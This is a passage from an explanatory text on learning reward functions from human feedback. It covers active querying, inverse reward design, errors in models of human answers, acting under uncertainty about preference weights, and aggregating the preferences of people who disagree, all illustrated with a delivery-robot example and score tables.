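$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t + \lambda_r \sigma^r_t + \lambda_d \sigma^d_t\big)$$

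Here $\mu^r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$ of a plan with $H$ steps, $\sigma^r_t$ and $\sigma^d_t$ are the uncertainties about the reward and about what will happen, and the $\lambda$s set the size of the bonuses. A similar term covers everything after the plan ends. The program then requests feedback on clips whose predicted rewards are high but uncertain. When it reaches its limit on requests, it switches from this planning to the policy it has learned.

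On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2's success rate averaged 76.1% over the whole of training, compared with 62.6% for a version without the bonuses or the special choice of questions. Removing only the special choice of questions lowered the average to 69.3%. Removing only the bonus for seeking uncertain rewards lowered it to 75.5%, so most of the gain came from other parts of the method. A program that knew the true reward answered the questions. UBP2 also learns a single reward, so it has not yet been shown to work for competing objectives. Deliberately visiting uncertain situations is also much more dangerous on a pavement than in a simulator.

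### Treating a written reward as evidence

A designer who has already written a reward has told the robot something, even if the numbers are wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their approach inverse reward design. They assume that the designer probably chose a reward that led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. If $\tilde{\mathbf{w}}$ is the set of weights that the designer wrote and $\mathbf{w}^*$ the set that they would really want, then

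$$P(\tilde{\mathbf{w}} \mid \mathbf{w}^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbf{w}^* \cdot \tilde{\boldsymbol\phi}\big)$$

where $\tilde{\boldsymbol\phi}$ lists the average results that the written weights produce in the training environment, and $\beta$ sets how good the designer is at writing rewards. The robot uses this formula in reverse to work out which true weights are plausible.

Suppose the designer tested the delivery robot when only A and C were available, and set the weight on speed to 0.8. Any weight above 0.5 would have led to A, so the test gives little reason to trust 0.8 over 0.6. Later, a new road allows a policy E that scores (8, 6). A is slightly better than E at a weight of 0.8 (8 against 7.6), but E is clearly better at 0.6 (7.2 against 6). A robot that takes the 0.8 literally stays with A. A robot that considers every weight from 0.5 to 1 and picks the policy with the highest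 worst-case score chooses E, which never scores below 7, while A can score as little as 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach on a grid where the designer had thought about grass and dirt but not lava. A robot that follows the reward literally may drive through lava because the reward doesn't penalise it. Under inverse reward design, any penalty for lava is plausible, because none would have changed the robot's behaviour in training. A robot that plans for the worst plausible reward therefore avoids the lava. This worked reliably when the robot had a sensor for each type of ground. It also helped when the robot had only 50 raw measurements and no lava sensor, but less so when the reward relied on a classifier trained without examples of lava. The tests used simple grids and no human designers.

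### When the model of the person is wrong

All these methods allow for noise in people's answers. Wirth, who studied expert comments on chess games as well as simulated tasks, concludes that noise is the most serious difficulty with human preferences. LEMUR still performed reasonably well when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the answers at random.

Random mistakes are easier to handle, however, because they tend to cancel out. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they are also most common when the choice matters least. An owner with a weight of 0.55 wrongly picks C 27% of the time, but C is only one point worse than A for that owner. Real people may also make mistakes when the difference is large, for example because they are tired or a short clip doesn't show the danger.

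Errors caused by the way a question is framed do not cancel out. Wilde and colleagues showed people the duration of each route next to the rules it broke. If seeing the durations made people care more about time than they otherwise would, asking more questions would have made the program more confident but not more accurate. The study didn't try other displays, so we can't tell from it how large this effect was.

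People may also be working out what they want as they answer. Almost half of Wilde and colleagues' participants said they would have liked to change their rules during the comparisons. The usual model treats every answer as evidence of one fixed utility function, even if the person has learned a lot between answers.

The wrong form of utility function can be the hardest error to notice. An owner who judges deliveries by the lower of their speed and safety scores would reveal this by choosing B, but a program that offers only policies that are best for some weighting of the two will never show them B. The owner will be asked to compare A and C, which they like equally little, and their mixed answers will look exactly like those of someone who gives speed and safety equal weight. Occasionally including an option that the model rates as poor would expose the mistake, though such questions usually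 provide no new information.

### Acting before the weights are known

Suppose that, after a few answers, the robot knows only that the weight on speed is somewhere from 0.3 to 0.7, with every value equally likely. It has several options:

| What the robot does | Score if the weight is 0.3 | Score if the weight is 0.7 | Average over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows A | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Follows C | 7 | 3 | 5 |
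| Follows B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tosses a coin between A and C | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Learns the weight, then follows A or C | 7 | 7 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the average score is the same as acting as if the average weights, here 0.5, were certain.

Asking the owner gives the best results but takes up their time. Learning whether the weight is above or below 0.5 gains the robot an average of one point per delivery. That is worth a question if the robot has 100 deliveries to make, but perhaps not if it has only one. In an emergency, there may be no time to ask.

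The robot can hedge by choosing the policy with the best worst case, which is B if it must use a single policy. Hedging loses an average of one point per delivery here, and the coin toss avoids that loss if the owner cares only about averages. With more uncertainty, hedging can make a robot too cautious. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as lava.

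Worst-case planning also depends on which policy the robot uses as its reference. If it measures gains and losses relative to B, then A and C could each turn out one point worse, so it stays with B. If it measures them relative to A, B could turn out three points worse and C four points worse, so it stays with A. The robot keeps the reference policy unless another is better for every plausible weight, so whoever chooses the reference influences what the robot does.

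A robot could instead consider only policies acceptable under all plausible weights. If a score of 4 is acceptable, B qualifies. If the owner requires 6, no policy does, and the robot must either ask or leave the parcel where it is.

### People who disagree

Suppose two customers share the robot. One is in a hurry and gives speed a weight of 0.9, while the other is cautious and gives it 0.2. Asked to choose between A and C, the hurried customer nearly always picks A and the cautious one nearly always picks C. If a program pools equal numbers of answers from each, it fits a weight of about 0.5, the weight of someone with no preference between A and C. If B scored (6, 6), the robot would follow B. The hurried customer would get a score of 6 instead of the 9 from A, and the cautious customer would get 6 instead of the 8 from C.

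The simplest solution is to follow A for one customer and C for the other. LEMUR's set of policies makes this possible, as do models with adjustable weights. But some decisions affect everyone at once. A dam has only one water level, and a robot carrying both customers' parcels makes only one trip. With B at its original (4, 4), the options for a shared trip are:

| Policy | Hurried customer | Cautious customer | Average | Lower of the two |
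|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5.5 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 8 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Averaging favours A. Protecting the worse-off customer favours the coin toss, or B if the robot can't choose at random.

The case for averaging is that it produces the most benefit overall and counts everyone equally. Harsanyi's theorem supports it for anyone who accepts the theorem's assumptions. Averaging also avoids large sacrifices for small gains. If 99 customers were in a hurry and one was cautious, choosing B over A would make each of the 99 lose five points so that the cautious one could gain two.

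The case for protecting the worst-off is that an average can hide a group that loses every time. The cautious customer gets 2 on every shared trip, and someone else's high score doesn't make up for that. People may also be more willing to accept a shared system if it treats nobody very badly.

Averaging also rewards people for exaggerating. If the cautious customer claims to care only about safety, the average weight on speed falls from 0.55 to 0.45, and the robot switches to C. That customer's true score rises from 2 to 8.

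Learned preferences make both rules harder to apply. Nabail and colleagues note that comparisons reveal only relative utility, not its scale. Adding 3 to all of the cautious customer's scores wouldn't change any of that customer's choices, but would make A the best single policy for the worse-off customer. Doubling both the scores and the noise $c$ wouldn't change the probability of any choice either, but would make C the best policy on average. Someone has to decide how to compare one person's gains with another's, because the answers don't contain that information.

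Some rules fall in between, such as the generalised Gini rule used by one of the methods LEMUR was compared with. It gives extra weight to whoever is worse off, and the designer has to choose that weight. For a shared trip with a single policy, the robot follows A until the weight on the worse-off customer reaches about 0.71, and B above that.
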